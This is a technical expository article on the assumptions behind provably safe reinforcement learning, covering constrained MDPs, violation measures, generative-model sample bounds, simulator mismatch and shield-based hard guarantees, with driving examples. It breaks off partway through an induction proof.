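# The assumptions behind provably safe reinforcement learning and how far they hold in practice

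## What a safety guarantee promises and why it needs assumptions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Learning this way is a problem when an error can cause serious harm, such as a car crash. Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that must respect a safety constraint while they pursue reward. Provably safe reinforcement learning adds a theorem that the agent will satisfy the constraint. The theorem always depends on assumptions about the agent's environment and what the agent knows at the start.

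Most of the theory models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), a formalism from 1950s operations research. In state $s$, the agent chooses an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a distribution over actions, in each state. Many of the theorems assume that time is divided into episodes of $H$ steps, with the environment reset after each. The value of a policy, $V_r^{\pi}$, is the average total reward it collects per episode, taken over the randomness in both the environment and the policy.

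An agent that learns over $K$ episodes plays a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$. Its regret is the total reward it gives up compared with following the best safe policy $\pi^*$ from the start:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi_k} \right)$$

Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than $K$, such as $\sqrt{K}$, because the average loss per episode then shrinks towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to $K$, that average does not shrink.

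Researchers have discussed risk in this setting since the 1990s. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1994 paper by Matthias Heger, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) classifies under worst-case criteria. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* supplied the mathematical framework that most of the theory still uses. In 2015 Javier García and Fernando Fernández published the first survey to classify the field's methods, separating those that change what the agent optimises from those that change how it explores. Two groups have since worked on guarantees, and they often mean different things by "safe". Learning theorists start from an unknown MDP and count samples, regret and violations, while control engineers start from a model of the machine and check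 each action against it.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal to the MDP, a safety utility $u(s,a)$, and a threshold $b$ for its expected total. With $\rho$ for the distribution of starting states, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} \; V_r^{\pi}(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_u^{\pi}(\rho) \ge b$$

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) sets a minimum on expected utility, using discounted sums instead of episode totals. Other papers count a safety cost and require its total to stay below a threshold, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. Suppose a car drives episodes of 100 steps and earns one unit of utility for each step in its lane. A threshold of 95 then allows it, on average, up to five steps out of lane per episode.

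An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that never randomises, but the constraint in a CMDP can make randomising necessary. For example, the best policy may have to mix a fast, careless way of driving with a slow, careful one so that the average exactly meets the threshold.

How hard the problem is depends on how much room the constraint leaves. The Slater constant measures that room as the margin by which the safest policy clears the threshold:

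$$\zeta = \max_{\pi} V_u^{\pi}(\rho) - b$$

If the most careful driving policy stays in lane for 99 steps on average, the margin $\zeta$ is 4. When $\zeta$ is close to zero, every acceptable policy barely meets the constraint, so a small estimation error can lead the learner to a policy that violates it. The margin matters most under strict feasibility, where the returned policy must satisfy $V_u^{\pi} \ge b$. Relaxed feasibility requires only $V_u^{\pi} \ge b - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Vaswani and colleagues prove that strict feasibility needs more data, by a factor that grows as $1/\zeta^2$.

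The CMDP is popular in large part because it is convenient. Expected totals add up, so $V_{r+\lambda u}^{\pi} = V_r^{\pi} + \lambda V_u^{\pi}$ for any weight $\lambda$ if both sums use the same discounting. An algorithm can therefore add the constraint term $\lambda u$ to the reward, solve an ordinary MDP, and adjust $\lambda$ until the constraint holds. Algorithms that alternate between the last two steps are called primal-dual methods. This convenience does not show that the average is the right quantity to constrain.

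### What an average can hide

The car could follow either of two policies under the limit of five steps out of lane. Policy A drifts over the line for four steps in every episode. Policy B drives perfectly in 19 episodes out of 20, but in the remaining one it leaves the road at step 21 and stays in a ditch for the last 80 steps. Policy B's expected total is 80/20 = 4, the same as policy A's, so both satisfy the constraint, and nothing in the CMDP favours policy A over policy B.

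Lowering the limit helps up to a point. The probability that the car leaves its lane during an episode cannot exceed the expected number of steps it spends outside. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate constraints on averages to constraints on probabilities. A limit of 5 gives no useful bound, because no probability exceeds 1. A limit of 0.01 caps the probability at 1%, but over 10,000 episodes that still allows the car to leave its lane in about 100, any of which may end in the ditch. The lower limit also forbids policy A, whose drifting may have harmed nobody.

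Wachi and colleagues list seven ways to write the safety constraint and divide them into those that bound an expectation and those that must hold with probability one. The second kind gives more safety but usually less reward. Engineers choose between them before any theorem is proved, and a correct proof about the wrong constraint does not prevent accidents.

### Safe when learning ends, or safe throughout

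Guarantees also differ in when the constraint has to hold. Some theorems cover only the policy that the agent returns at the end of training. That is enough if the agent trains in a simulator or on recorded data, but an agent that learns on a public road could violate the constraint there before training ends.

A weak guarantee for the learning period bounds the sum of the violations, $\sum_k (b - V_u^{\pi_k})$. Terms in this sum can be negative, so a very cautious episode can offset a dangerous one. Suppose the car alternates between a policy that averages 93 steps in lane and one that averages 97, against a threshold of 95. The violations are +2 and −2, so their sum is zero after any even number of episodes, although every second policy is unsafe. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, argue that this cancellation reflects a defect in the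 algorithms, which a sharper proof would not remove. Primal-dual methods oscillate around the optimum and converge only on average, and the paper's experiments show these oscillations in simple environments.

The stricter measure keeps only the positive parts, $\sum_k [\,b - V_u^{\pi_k}]_+$, where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. By this measure, the alternating car accumulates 1,000 units of violation over 1,000 episodes. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) bounded the stricter sum for algorithms that plan by linear programming, but could bound only the cancelling sum for primal-dual algorithms, and left closing this gap as an open question. Müller and colleagues closed the gap with an efficient algorithm that adds a regularising term to damp the swings. Their bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so violations are small in most episodes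 but can still occur. For example, a total violation of 100 over 10,000 episodes could consist of 100 episodes that each miss the threshold by a full unit.

The swings also make it unclear what "the final policy is safe" means. Many of these algorithms return a mixture policy, which draws one of the $K$ policies at random and plays it. For the alternating car, the mixture averages exactly 95 and passes, yet half the draws produce the 93-step policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that under relaxed feasibility, an agent learning by interaction needs no more data than in an unconstrained MDP, up to logarithmic factors, but its guarantee is still for a mixture of all the policies the agent played.

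A stronger kind of theorem guarantees zero violation in every episode, meaning $V_u^{\pi_k} \ge b$ for each $k$ from 1 to $K$. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a class of large environments while keeping regret near $\sqrt{K}$. The constraint applies to each policy's expected total, not to the outcome of any single episode. An agent could play policy B from the example in every episode, put the car in the ditch once in twenty, and still have zero violations.

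Only a constraint on single steps, or on the realised total of each episode, rules out policy B. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, require the safety cost of the chosen action to stay below a limit $\tau$ at every step of every episode. Kitamura and colleagues object that such rules can be too strict, because a drone may draw a lot of power for a while without harm, as long as it does not drain its battery. This objection holds against a fixed limit, but Wachi and colleagues describe a limit that changes at each step. If the permitted cost is whatever remains of the episode's budget, the per-step rule is equivalent to a cap on the realised total, which is the kind of constraint that suits the drone example.

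### High probability and certainty

The last distinction is how certain the guarantee is. Krasowski and colleagues sort safe reinforcement learning into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees, and call only the last "provably safe". A hard guarantee works by induction. A verifier approves an action only if every state that could follow is safe and itself offers at least one approved action. An agent that starts in such a state and takes only approved actions therefore stays safe until the episode ends. Control engineers often build the verifier as a shield, a component that blocks or replaces any action it cannot approve. The result includes no probability of failure because it assumes that the model's predicted outcomes include everything the real system can do that affects safety. Krasowski and colleagues state that the method does not apply where no such model exists.

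Learning theorists, who have to estimate the environment from random samples, prove statements of a different form:

> If assumptions 1 to $m$ hold, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the constraint holds.

Kitamura and colleagues prove a typical guarantee. If the transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features, and the agent already has a policy that clears the threshold by a margin $\xi$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every policy the agent plays is safe.

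$\delta$ is the chance, over the whole run, that unlucky samples mislead the agent's estimates. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to one run in twenty may carry no guarantee, which does not mean that 5% of episodes are unsafe. In the bounds of Vaswani and colleagues, the amount of data grows with $\log(1/\delta)$, so lowering $\delta$ from one in twenty to one in a million takes less than five times as many samples. But the probability is conditional on the assumptions. If the transitions are not linear in those features, the true chance of a violation could be anything, whatever $\delta$ the designer chooses. A designer who wants to know how safe the system is should therefore spend most of the effort checking the assumptions.

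### Two environments that no learner can tell apart

A safety guarantee needs assumptions because no agent, however clever, can learn what is dangerous from experience alone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent has two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no way to know which is which. A variant with one harmless action shows what an agent can lose by being cautious.

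Two hypothetical environments, Heaven and Hell, have the same two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the state unchanged, and "go" cannot be undone. In Heaven, "go" leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, but in Hell it leads to a state that gives 0 forever and counts as a safety violation.

1. As long as the agent plays "stay", it sees exactly the same data in Heaven and in Hell.
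2. The agent's choices depend only on the data so far and on its own random draws. The probability $p_T$ that it has tried "go" within the first $T$ steps is therefore the same in both environments.
3. In Hell, trying "go" is the violation. An agent that is safe there with probability at least $1-\delta$ must keep $p_T \le \delta$, however large $T$ becomes.
4. In Heaven, the same agent is then still playing "stay" after $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$, and it has lost 1/2 at nearly every step. Its expected regret is at least about $(1-\delta)\,T/2$. For $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 steps that comes to 4,750, and it keeps growing in proportion to $T$.
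5. Conversely, an agent whose regret in Heaven grows more slowly than $T$ must have $p_T$ approach 1, and in Hell that agent is almost certain to end up in the fatal state.

Waiting longer does not help the agent, because all its data come from "stay" and carry no information about "go". Randomising does not help either, because an agent that tries "go" with probability one half does badly in both places.

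The difficulty extends beyond toy examples. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents whose performance converges to the best achievable in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep exploring everything. The paper proves that, with probability one, any given event will either happen or at some point become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent will therefore either be destroyed or become so incapacitated that it could no longer cause its own destruction. The proof assumes that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had recognised such a course could stop exploring. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) similarly concludes that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments, a result it credits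 to Marcus Hutter's work of 2005.

Engineers may not need a controller that copes with every computable environment, but ruling some out is an assumption, and the safety proof will depend on it. Plaut and colleagues group the available assumptions into recoverable errors, prior knowledge and outside help. A finer division gives seven, and each interferes with a different step of the argument.

- A generative model, an oracle that returns a sampled next state for any state and action, lets the learner try "go" on the oracle before trying it in the world.
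- If the learner knows the transitions, it can compute where "go" leads.
- Linear structure makes untried actions predictable from tried ones, so two environments that agree on sufficiently varied data must agree about "go" as well.
- Smoothness ties "go" only to actions that resemble it, and a learner with valid uncertainty estimates can approach it in small steps and turn back if the estimates worsen.
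- A safe policy with a margin lets the learner try "go" with a small probability while the expected total stays within the limit, though it does not help where a single trial is unacceptable ("stay" was a safe policy all along).
- If mistakes can be undone, "go" costs only a bounded loss in Hell, and if the agent has a mentor, it can ask before it acts.
- A correct and observable definition of unsafe ensures that the data and the constraint concern the real danger; without one, the learner might not recognise Hell even after arriving.

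Most proofs need more than one of these assumptions. Amani and colleagues, who allow no violation from the first step onwards, assume both linear structure and a known safe action in every state. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that, without outside help, two earlier papers on irreversible costs needed three assumptions together: a strictly safe policy known in advance, periodic resets, and safety costs that the agent can observe.

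## Access to a generative model

The first assumption is access to a generative model. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) defines this as a randomised algorithm that takes a state-action pair $(s,a)$ as input and outputs the reward and a next state $s'$ drawn from $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$. The learner can choose any $s$, so it can find out what happens when a car brakes hard on ice without first driving a car onto ice. It receives random draws from $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ but not the probabilities themselves.

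The idea dates from the late 1990s. In *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*, Kearns and Singh wanted to compare learning algorithms without the quality of exploration affecting the result. They imagined an idealised subroutine that returns a random next state for every state-action pair in a single call, as if a perfect exploration policy had tried each pair equally often. They pointed out that no such policy may exist, because some states can be very hard to reach, and that the transitions from one call usually do not form a trajectory a robot could follow.

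Other forms of access give the learner either more or less than a generative model does. The table compares them using the Heaven or Hell example, where the action "go" has either a very good or a fatal outcome.

| Form of access | What the learner can sample | How it finds out where "go" leads |
|---|---|---|
| Known transitions | Nothing, since it has every probability already | By calculation |
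| Generative model | Any action in any state | By calling the oracle |
| Simulator with save points | Any action in a state that an earlier simulated run reached | By reaching the state in simulation, then sampling |
| Online interaction | The action it takes, in the state it is in | By playing "go" for real |
| Fixed data | Nothing new | From a record of someone else playing "go" |
| Learned generative network | Draws from an estimate of $P$ | From the estimate, if the training data include "go" |

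*Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online bibliography, sorts the theory in a similar way and notes that any result for a single stream of experience also holds under a generative model. The learner can use the model to simulate such a stream. The reverse is not true, because an agent in the world cannot jump to a state of its choice.

The term "generative model" is easily confused with generative AI. The theorems require samples from $P$ itself, whereas a neural network that predicts the next state or video frame samples from its own estimate of $P$. If the training data contains no examples of the action "go", the network's prediction for "go" is a guess.

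Fixed data have the same gap, which appears in a bound by Kearns and Singh. When one fixed policy collects all the data, the bound grows by a factor that depends on $1/p$, where $p$ is the long-run frequency of the rarest state-action pair. A policy that never plays "go" has $p = 0$, which makes the bound infinite. To avoid this, Kearns and Singh delete the rare pairs from the model and look for the best policy in what remains. In Heaven or Hell this deletes "go", which keeps the agent safe in Hell but halves its reward in Heaven.

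### What the oracle removes

With a generative model, the learner does not have to explore, because it can learn about a state without reaching it. The two-environment argument then fails at its first step. A single call on "go" returns the good state in Heaven and the fatal state in Hell, so the data from the two environments now differ. The call that returns the fatal state takes no more resources than any other call and harms no one.

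Checking for rare dangers still takes many calls to the model. If "go" is fatal with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no fatal outcome in $N$ calls is $(1-p)^N$. Ruling out a fatality rate of $p$ or more with confidence $1-\delta$ therefore takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/p$ calls with no fatal outcome. For a rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, that is about three million calls. On a real road, three million trials at that rate would cause three fatal accidents on average.

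### From samples to a safe policy

Vaswani and colleagues turn such samples into a policy for a CMDP. Their discounted sums weight a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so rewards much further ahead than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps count for little. For $\gamma = 0.9$ this effective horizon is 10 steps, and since each step earns at most 1, no policy can have a value above 10. The algorithm has five steps.

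1. For each of the $S \times A$ state-action pairs, call the oracle $N$ times. The estimate $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the fraction of those calls that returned $s'$.
2. Build an empirical CMDP that uses $\hat P$ in place of $P$ and a shifted threshold $b'$ in place of $b$. Add a tiny random amount to each reward. This breaks ties, so that every state has one clearly best action, which the proof needs.
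3. With the current multiplier $\lambda_t$, which starts at zero, find the best policy $\hat\pi_t$ for the ordinary MDP with reward $r + \lambda_t u$. Any standard planner will do.
4. Update the multiplier to $\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \eta\,(\hat V_u^{\hat\pi_t} - b')$, where $\eta$ is a step size, then clip it to a fixed range and round it to a grid. The multiplier rises when the policy misses the threshold and falls when the policy clears it.
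5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 $T$ times and return $\bar\pi$, the mixture of all $T$ policies.

The learner calls the oracle only in step 1 and then computes on $\hat P$. The multiplier's oscillations, which endanger an agent that learns in the real world, therefore occur only in that computation.

Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm lowers the threshold $b$ by $3\varepsilon/8$ so that estimation error does not rule out the best policy. Strict feasibility requires a buffer, so the algorithm raises the threshold to $b' = b + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is proportional to $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$ and $\zeta$ is the Slater constant.

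The proof uses the generative model to bound the gap between a policy's true utility and its utility in the empirical CMDP. With $N$ samples of every pair, the gap for the returned mixture is, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\left| V_u^{\bar\pi} - \hat V_u^{\bar\pi} \right| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(1-\gamma)^3}}$$

This bound holds whichever action the planner chooses in each state, because every state-action pair has at least $N$ samples. An online learner has few samples of the actions it avoided, so it has no such bound for a policy that uses them.

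Strict feasibility then follows in one line. The alternating updates leave the mixture at most a small amount $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ short of $b'$ in the empirical CMDP. If the estimation gap is at most $\Delta - \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, then

$$V_u^{\bar\pi} \;\ge\; \hat V_u^{\bar\pi} - (\Delta - \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}) \;\ge\; (b + \Delta - \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}) - (\Delta - \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}) \;=\; b$$

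The buffer costs reward. Tightening the constraint by one unit can cost as much reward as the optimal multiplier, which Vaswani and colleagues bound by roughly $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, the buffer must therefore be no larger than the order of $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, and the estimation gap has to fit inside it. Setting the square root above equal to $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$ gives the number of samples per pair for strict feasibility. Under relaxed feasibility the square root only has to be about $\varepsilon$. Over all $SA$ pairs, the totals are

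$$\text{relaxed: } \tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\right) \qquad \text{strict: } \tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms.

Both rates are optimal in the worst case. The relaxed rate matches the known lower bound for unconstrained MDPs. For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound with a family of $SA+1$ CMDPs that share one structure and differ only in the probability of remaining in certain states. An error of $\varepsilon'$ in the estimated utility can make the best policy look infeasible, and choosing another policy can reduce the reward by $\varepsilon'/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$, so any algorithm needs enough samples to distinguish these CMDPs. Their algorithm takes $\zeta$ as an input, but the learner can estimate it to within a factor of two with extra calls to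 the generative model.

### What the rates mean in numbers

The table uses a small problem with $S = 100$ states, $A = 4$ actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It omits constants and logarithmic factors and assumes a simulator that returns a million samples per second.

| Requirement | $\zeta$ | Total calls | Calls per pair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | any | $4 \times 10^{7}$ | $10^{5}$ | 40 seconds |
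| Strict | 1 | $4 \times 10^{9}$ | $10^{7}$ | 67 minutes |
| Strict | 0.1 | $4 \times 10^{11}$ | $10^{9}$ | 4.6 days |
| Strict | 0.01 | $4 \times 10^{13}$ | $10^{11}$ | 1.3 years |

The ratio of strict to relaxed sample complexity is $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$. It falls to 1 only when $\zeta$ reaches its maximum of 10, where the threshold is zero and the constraint excludes nothing. As $\zeta$ approaches zero, the ratio grows without bound, so even a fast simulator can't generate enough samples when the constraint only just admits a safe policy.

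These figures show how the number of samples required scales, but they are not suitable for deciding how many to draw. Restoring the constants and logarithms from the proof multiplies the relaxed figure for this example by more than 100,000. Engineers who use far fewer samples may well get a good policy, but the theorem does not cover it.

The relaxed guarantee also holds when the empirical model leaves out rare failures, which a safety engineer might not accept. With 100,000 calls per pair, an outcome with a probability of one in a million is missing from $\hat P$ about 90% of the time. The theorem is still correct, because an outcome that rare can change the discounted utility by at most about 0.0001, far below $\varepsilon$. Kearns and Singh had found something similar for ordinary MDPs. The number of samples per pair that is enough for a near-optimal policy grows only with the logarithm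 of the number of states, although the estimated transition table is then a terrible approximation of the true one.

Both rates grow with the number of states, which rules out most physical machines. Ten quantities with ten levels each already make $10^{10}$ states, and the relaxed figure becomes $4 \times 10^{15}$. Kearns, Mansour and Ng avoid this dependence by sampling only around the current state. Their planner calls the oracle several times for each action and repeats this from every state it gets back, building a tree of possible futures. The work grows exponentially with the effective horizon, however. For the example above, with hidden constants again set to one, their expression comes to about $10^{120}$, and it covers only reward, with no safety constraint. Linear structure offers a less demanding alternative but requires another assumption.

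### Several constraints and endless tasks

Real machines usually have to operate under more than one constraint. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the algorithm to $d$ constraints by giving each its own multiplier. The relaxed bound grows in proportion to $d$ and the strict bound in proportion to $d^3$, so the strict bound is 125 times as large for five constraints as for one. Some of this growth may come from the proof method. For relaxed feasibility, Buckley and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm whose bound grows only with the logarithm of $d$, though it grows with $S^2$ instead of $S$.

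Discounting is a poor fit for a machine that runs for years, because it gives almost no weight today to a violation next month. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) constrains the long-run average per step instead. Its bounds replace the effective horizon with two other quantities. The first, written here as $h$, is an upper bound on how far the starting state can shift a policy's total relative to its long-run average. The second, $B$, is an upper bound on the expected time before a policy settles into the states it will keep revisiting. The number of samples needed scales as $SA(B+h)/\varepsilon^2$ for relaxed feasibility and $SA(B+h)/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility, so strict feasibility again multiplies the samples needed by $1/\zeta^2$.

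Wei and colleagues assume that someone supplies $h$ and $B$, and that both hold for every deterministic policy. The small example above has $4^{100}$ of those, about $10^{60}$, so nobody can check them one by one. They also assume a condition on how variance builds up under each policy. The output is a mixture that draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. The constraint is satisfied on average over all draws, but a car that draws the careless policy never switches to another.

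### The same rate without the oracle

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* reaches these rates with an agent that can only act and observe. It proves that about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of $H$ steps are enough for relaxed feasibility, and about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility. The exponents match those of Vaswani and colleagues when $H$ takes the place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The paper concludes that learning online is as easy as learning with a generative model.

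That is true of the amount of data but not of safety during learning, because the online agent has to collect its samples by acting. The algorithm encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions by adding a bonus to their estimated reward and subtracting a bonus from their estimated safety cost. Before any data arrive, every policy has an estimated cost of zero and the highest possible estimated reward, so the agent will soon choose "go". In theory, the damage lasts at most one episode because the episodic setting then resets the environment, but in practice a reset does not repair a crashed car.

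The theorems do limit violations during learning, in the weak sense that lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The paper takes the positive part of the whole sum, $\big(\sum_k (V_c^{\pi_k} - b)\big)_+$, where $V_c$ is the expected safety cost per episode and $b$ its cap. Under strict feasibility the algorithm plans against a cap that is lower by $\Delta = \zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$. Apart from optimisation error, constants and logarithms, the total violation after $K$ episodes is at most

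$$\sqrt{SAH^3K} \;-\; K\Delta$$

The square-root term accounts for the excess cost while the agent learns the transitions, and $K\Delta$ is subtracted because the agent aims below the cap. For $S = 100$, $A = 4$, $H = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 1$, this bound reaches 20 million units of cost after four billion episodes and returns to zero only after 16 billion. A single episode can exceed the cap by at most 10 units, so the bound at its peak allows two million episodes with the largest possible violation. The agent may do much better, since this is an upper limit. But the "zero violation" in the paper's strict result describes only the mixture that the agent returns at the end.

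The paper describes its work as building on a known safe policy, but the algorithm neither takes such a policy as input nor falls back on one. Its inputs do include the Slater constant and the reward and cost functions. With a generative model, the same agent could make all its mistakes in simulation, but the sample counts do not distinguish those from mistakes made in the real environment.

### When the oracle is a simulator

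The assumption holds exactly in a few settings, such as board games and software, where the program that defines the target can serve as the oracle. Buckley and colleagues suggest that simulation or real-world data collection can supply the samples in many applications. But data collection on a physical machine meets the definition only if engineers can put the machine into any state, including the moment before a crash, and repeat every action there thousands of times. Engineers can almost never do this, so in practice the oracle is a physics simulator.

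A simulator is a perfect generative model of the simulated system. The learner samples from $P_{\text{sim}}$, the theorem certifies the policy under $P_{\text{sim}}$, and the certificate covers the real machine only as far as the two agree. Let $\beta$ be the largest difference, over all states, actions and sets of next states, between the probability that the simulator gives to a set and the probability that the world gives to it. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. If each step earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility, then for any policy

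$$\left| V_{u,\text{sim}}^{\pi} - V_{u,\text{real}}^{\pi} \right| \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \beta\,(H-h) \;=\; \frac{\beta\,H(H-1)}{2}$$

An error at step $h$ can affect at most the $H-h$ steps that remain, and the bound adds these up, so it grows with the square of the horizon. The car from the earlier examples drives for 100 steps and must stay in its lane for at least 95 of them on average. The bound for the car is $4{,}950\,\beta$, so if the simulator is off by one part in a thousand, its estimate of that average can be wrong by almost five steps.

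An ordinary error in the simulator can produce this worst case. Suppose the real road has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of sending the car into the ditch for good, and the simulator leaves this out. A policy that scores a perfect 100 in simulation then averages about 95.2 on the road, which is still above the threshold of 95, even though it puts the car in the ditch in about 9% of episodes.

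Drawing more samples shrinks the gap between $\hat P$ and $P_{\text{sim}}$, but not the gap between $P_{\text{sim}}$ and the world. The buffer that Vaswani and colleagues add for strict feasibility covers only sampling error. In the numerical example with $\zeta = 1$, this buffer is at most about 0.01. The discounted version of the bound is $\gamma\beta/(1-\gamma)^2 = 90\beta$, so a mismatch of one part in 9,000 could use up the whole buffer.

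Engineers who know $\beta$ can enlarge the buffer to cover it, but only if some policy still meets the raised threshold. The most careful driving policy has a margin of 4 steps, which covers a mismatch of up to 4/4,950, or about one part in 1,200. The Slater constant therefore limits how inaccurate a simulator can be, as well as how many samples strict feasibility requires.

Finding $\beta$ is harder. An engineer can compare the simulator with the machine only on transitions the machine has made, and everyone has tried to avoid the dangerous ones. For example, a simulator of Heaven fits all the data from Hell until somebody plays "go". Total variation is also too strict a measure for smooth physical motion. If both systems are deterministic and the simulator places the car one millimetre from where it ends up, the distance takes its maximum value of 1. A useful bound for such systems must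 also assume that small displacements have small consequences.

### Planning for an inaccurate simulator

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning accepts that the simulator is wrong and plans for the worst model in its neighbourhood. Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces*, give the example of a self-driving car, for which nobody can model road conditions, brightness and tyre pressure exactly, and all three change over time. Around the simulator's prediction for each state and action, they draw a set of alternatives

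$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a} = \{\, p : D\big(p \,\|\, P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \kappa \,\}$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two probability distributions and $\kappa$ is the radius of the set. The robust value of a policy is its lowest value over all models that stay inside these sets, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest robust value. Ramesh and colleagues apply this to reward, but a designer can take the same minimum over safety utility. If the real machine lies inside the sets, its utility is at least the robust one, and a policy that meets the constraint in the worst case also meets it on the machine.

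Their learner still relies on a generative model, because it always queries the simulator at the state and action where its estimate is most uncertain. The number of queries does not depend on the number of states if the dynamics satisfy a formal smoothness condition. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the three distances they study, the bound on the number of queries contains a factor that grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it becomes very large for long horizons.

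The choice of distance matters for safety. Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets contain only models whose outcomes are all possible in the simulator. If the simulator gives the ditch a probability of zero, so does every model in the set, and the robust policy takes no precautions against it. Total variation sets include models in which the ditch is possible, since they allow a fraction $\kappa$ of the probability to move to any state.

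Such a broad uncertainty set makes policies cautious. With a total variation radius of 0.001, the worst case for the most careful driving policy falls from 99 steps in lane to about 94. No policy then meets the threshold of 95, so the designer has to build a better simulator, accept a lower threshold or give up the guarantee.

Ramesh and colleagues test their method by shifting the dynamics of standard simulated environments, and it performs well. The experimenter chooses the size of the shift in such tests, but on a physical machine it depends on real-world conditions. The theory takes the radius $\kappa$ as given. A car maker could estimate $\kappa$ for dry roads from ordinary driving, but would need data from real skids to estimate it for a skid on ice at motorway speed.

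## Known transitions

The strongest guarantee in the field is a hard guarantee, under which the agent never executes an unsafe action, during training or afterwards. It assumes that the designer has a correct model of the transitions, or at least of the part that affects safety. For example, a car maker can give this guarantee without knowing how often cars skid, as long as it knows the worst that a skid can do.

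Even with such a model, an agent still has something to learn. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these models deal only with safety and usually permit many actions. For example, a model of braking distances rules out driving too close to an obstacle, and reinforcement learning then finds which of the remaining speeds is best for the journey.

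### The proof

For each state $s$ and action $a$, let $F(s,a)$ be the set of next states that the model considers possible. Let $S_{\text{safe}}$ be the set of states that meet the safety specification. Staying in $S_{\text{safe}}$ for the moment is not enough, because a car one metre from a wall at 20 m/s has not crashed yet. The proof therefore uses a smaller set $C \subseteq S_{\text{safe}}$, which control engineers call a control invariant set. From every state in $C$, at least one action keeps the system in $C$, whichever possible outcome occurs:

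$$\text{for every } s \in C \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } F(s,a) \subseteq C$$

The safety function $\varphi$ approves exactly the actions that do this:

$$\varphi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in C \text{ and } F(s,a) \subseteq C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The provably safe actions in a state are $A_\varphi(s) = \{a : \varphi(s,a) = 1\}$. Krasowski and colleagues define $\varphi$ more broadly, so that it can also check whether the system ends up in a set like $C$ after several steps. In either form, $\varphi$ may reject a safe action, but it must never approve an unsafe one.

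The theorem states that an agent that starts in $C$ and executes only provably safe actions never leaves $S_{\text{safe}}$. The proof is by induction.

1. The initial state $s_0$ is in $C$.
2. If $s_t$ is in $C$, then $A_\varphi(s_t)$ contains at least one action, because $C$ is invariant. The agent executes an action $a_t$ from this set, so $F(s_t,a_t) \subseteq C$.
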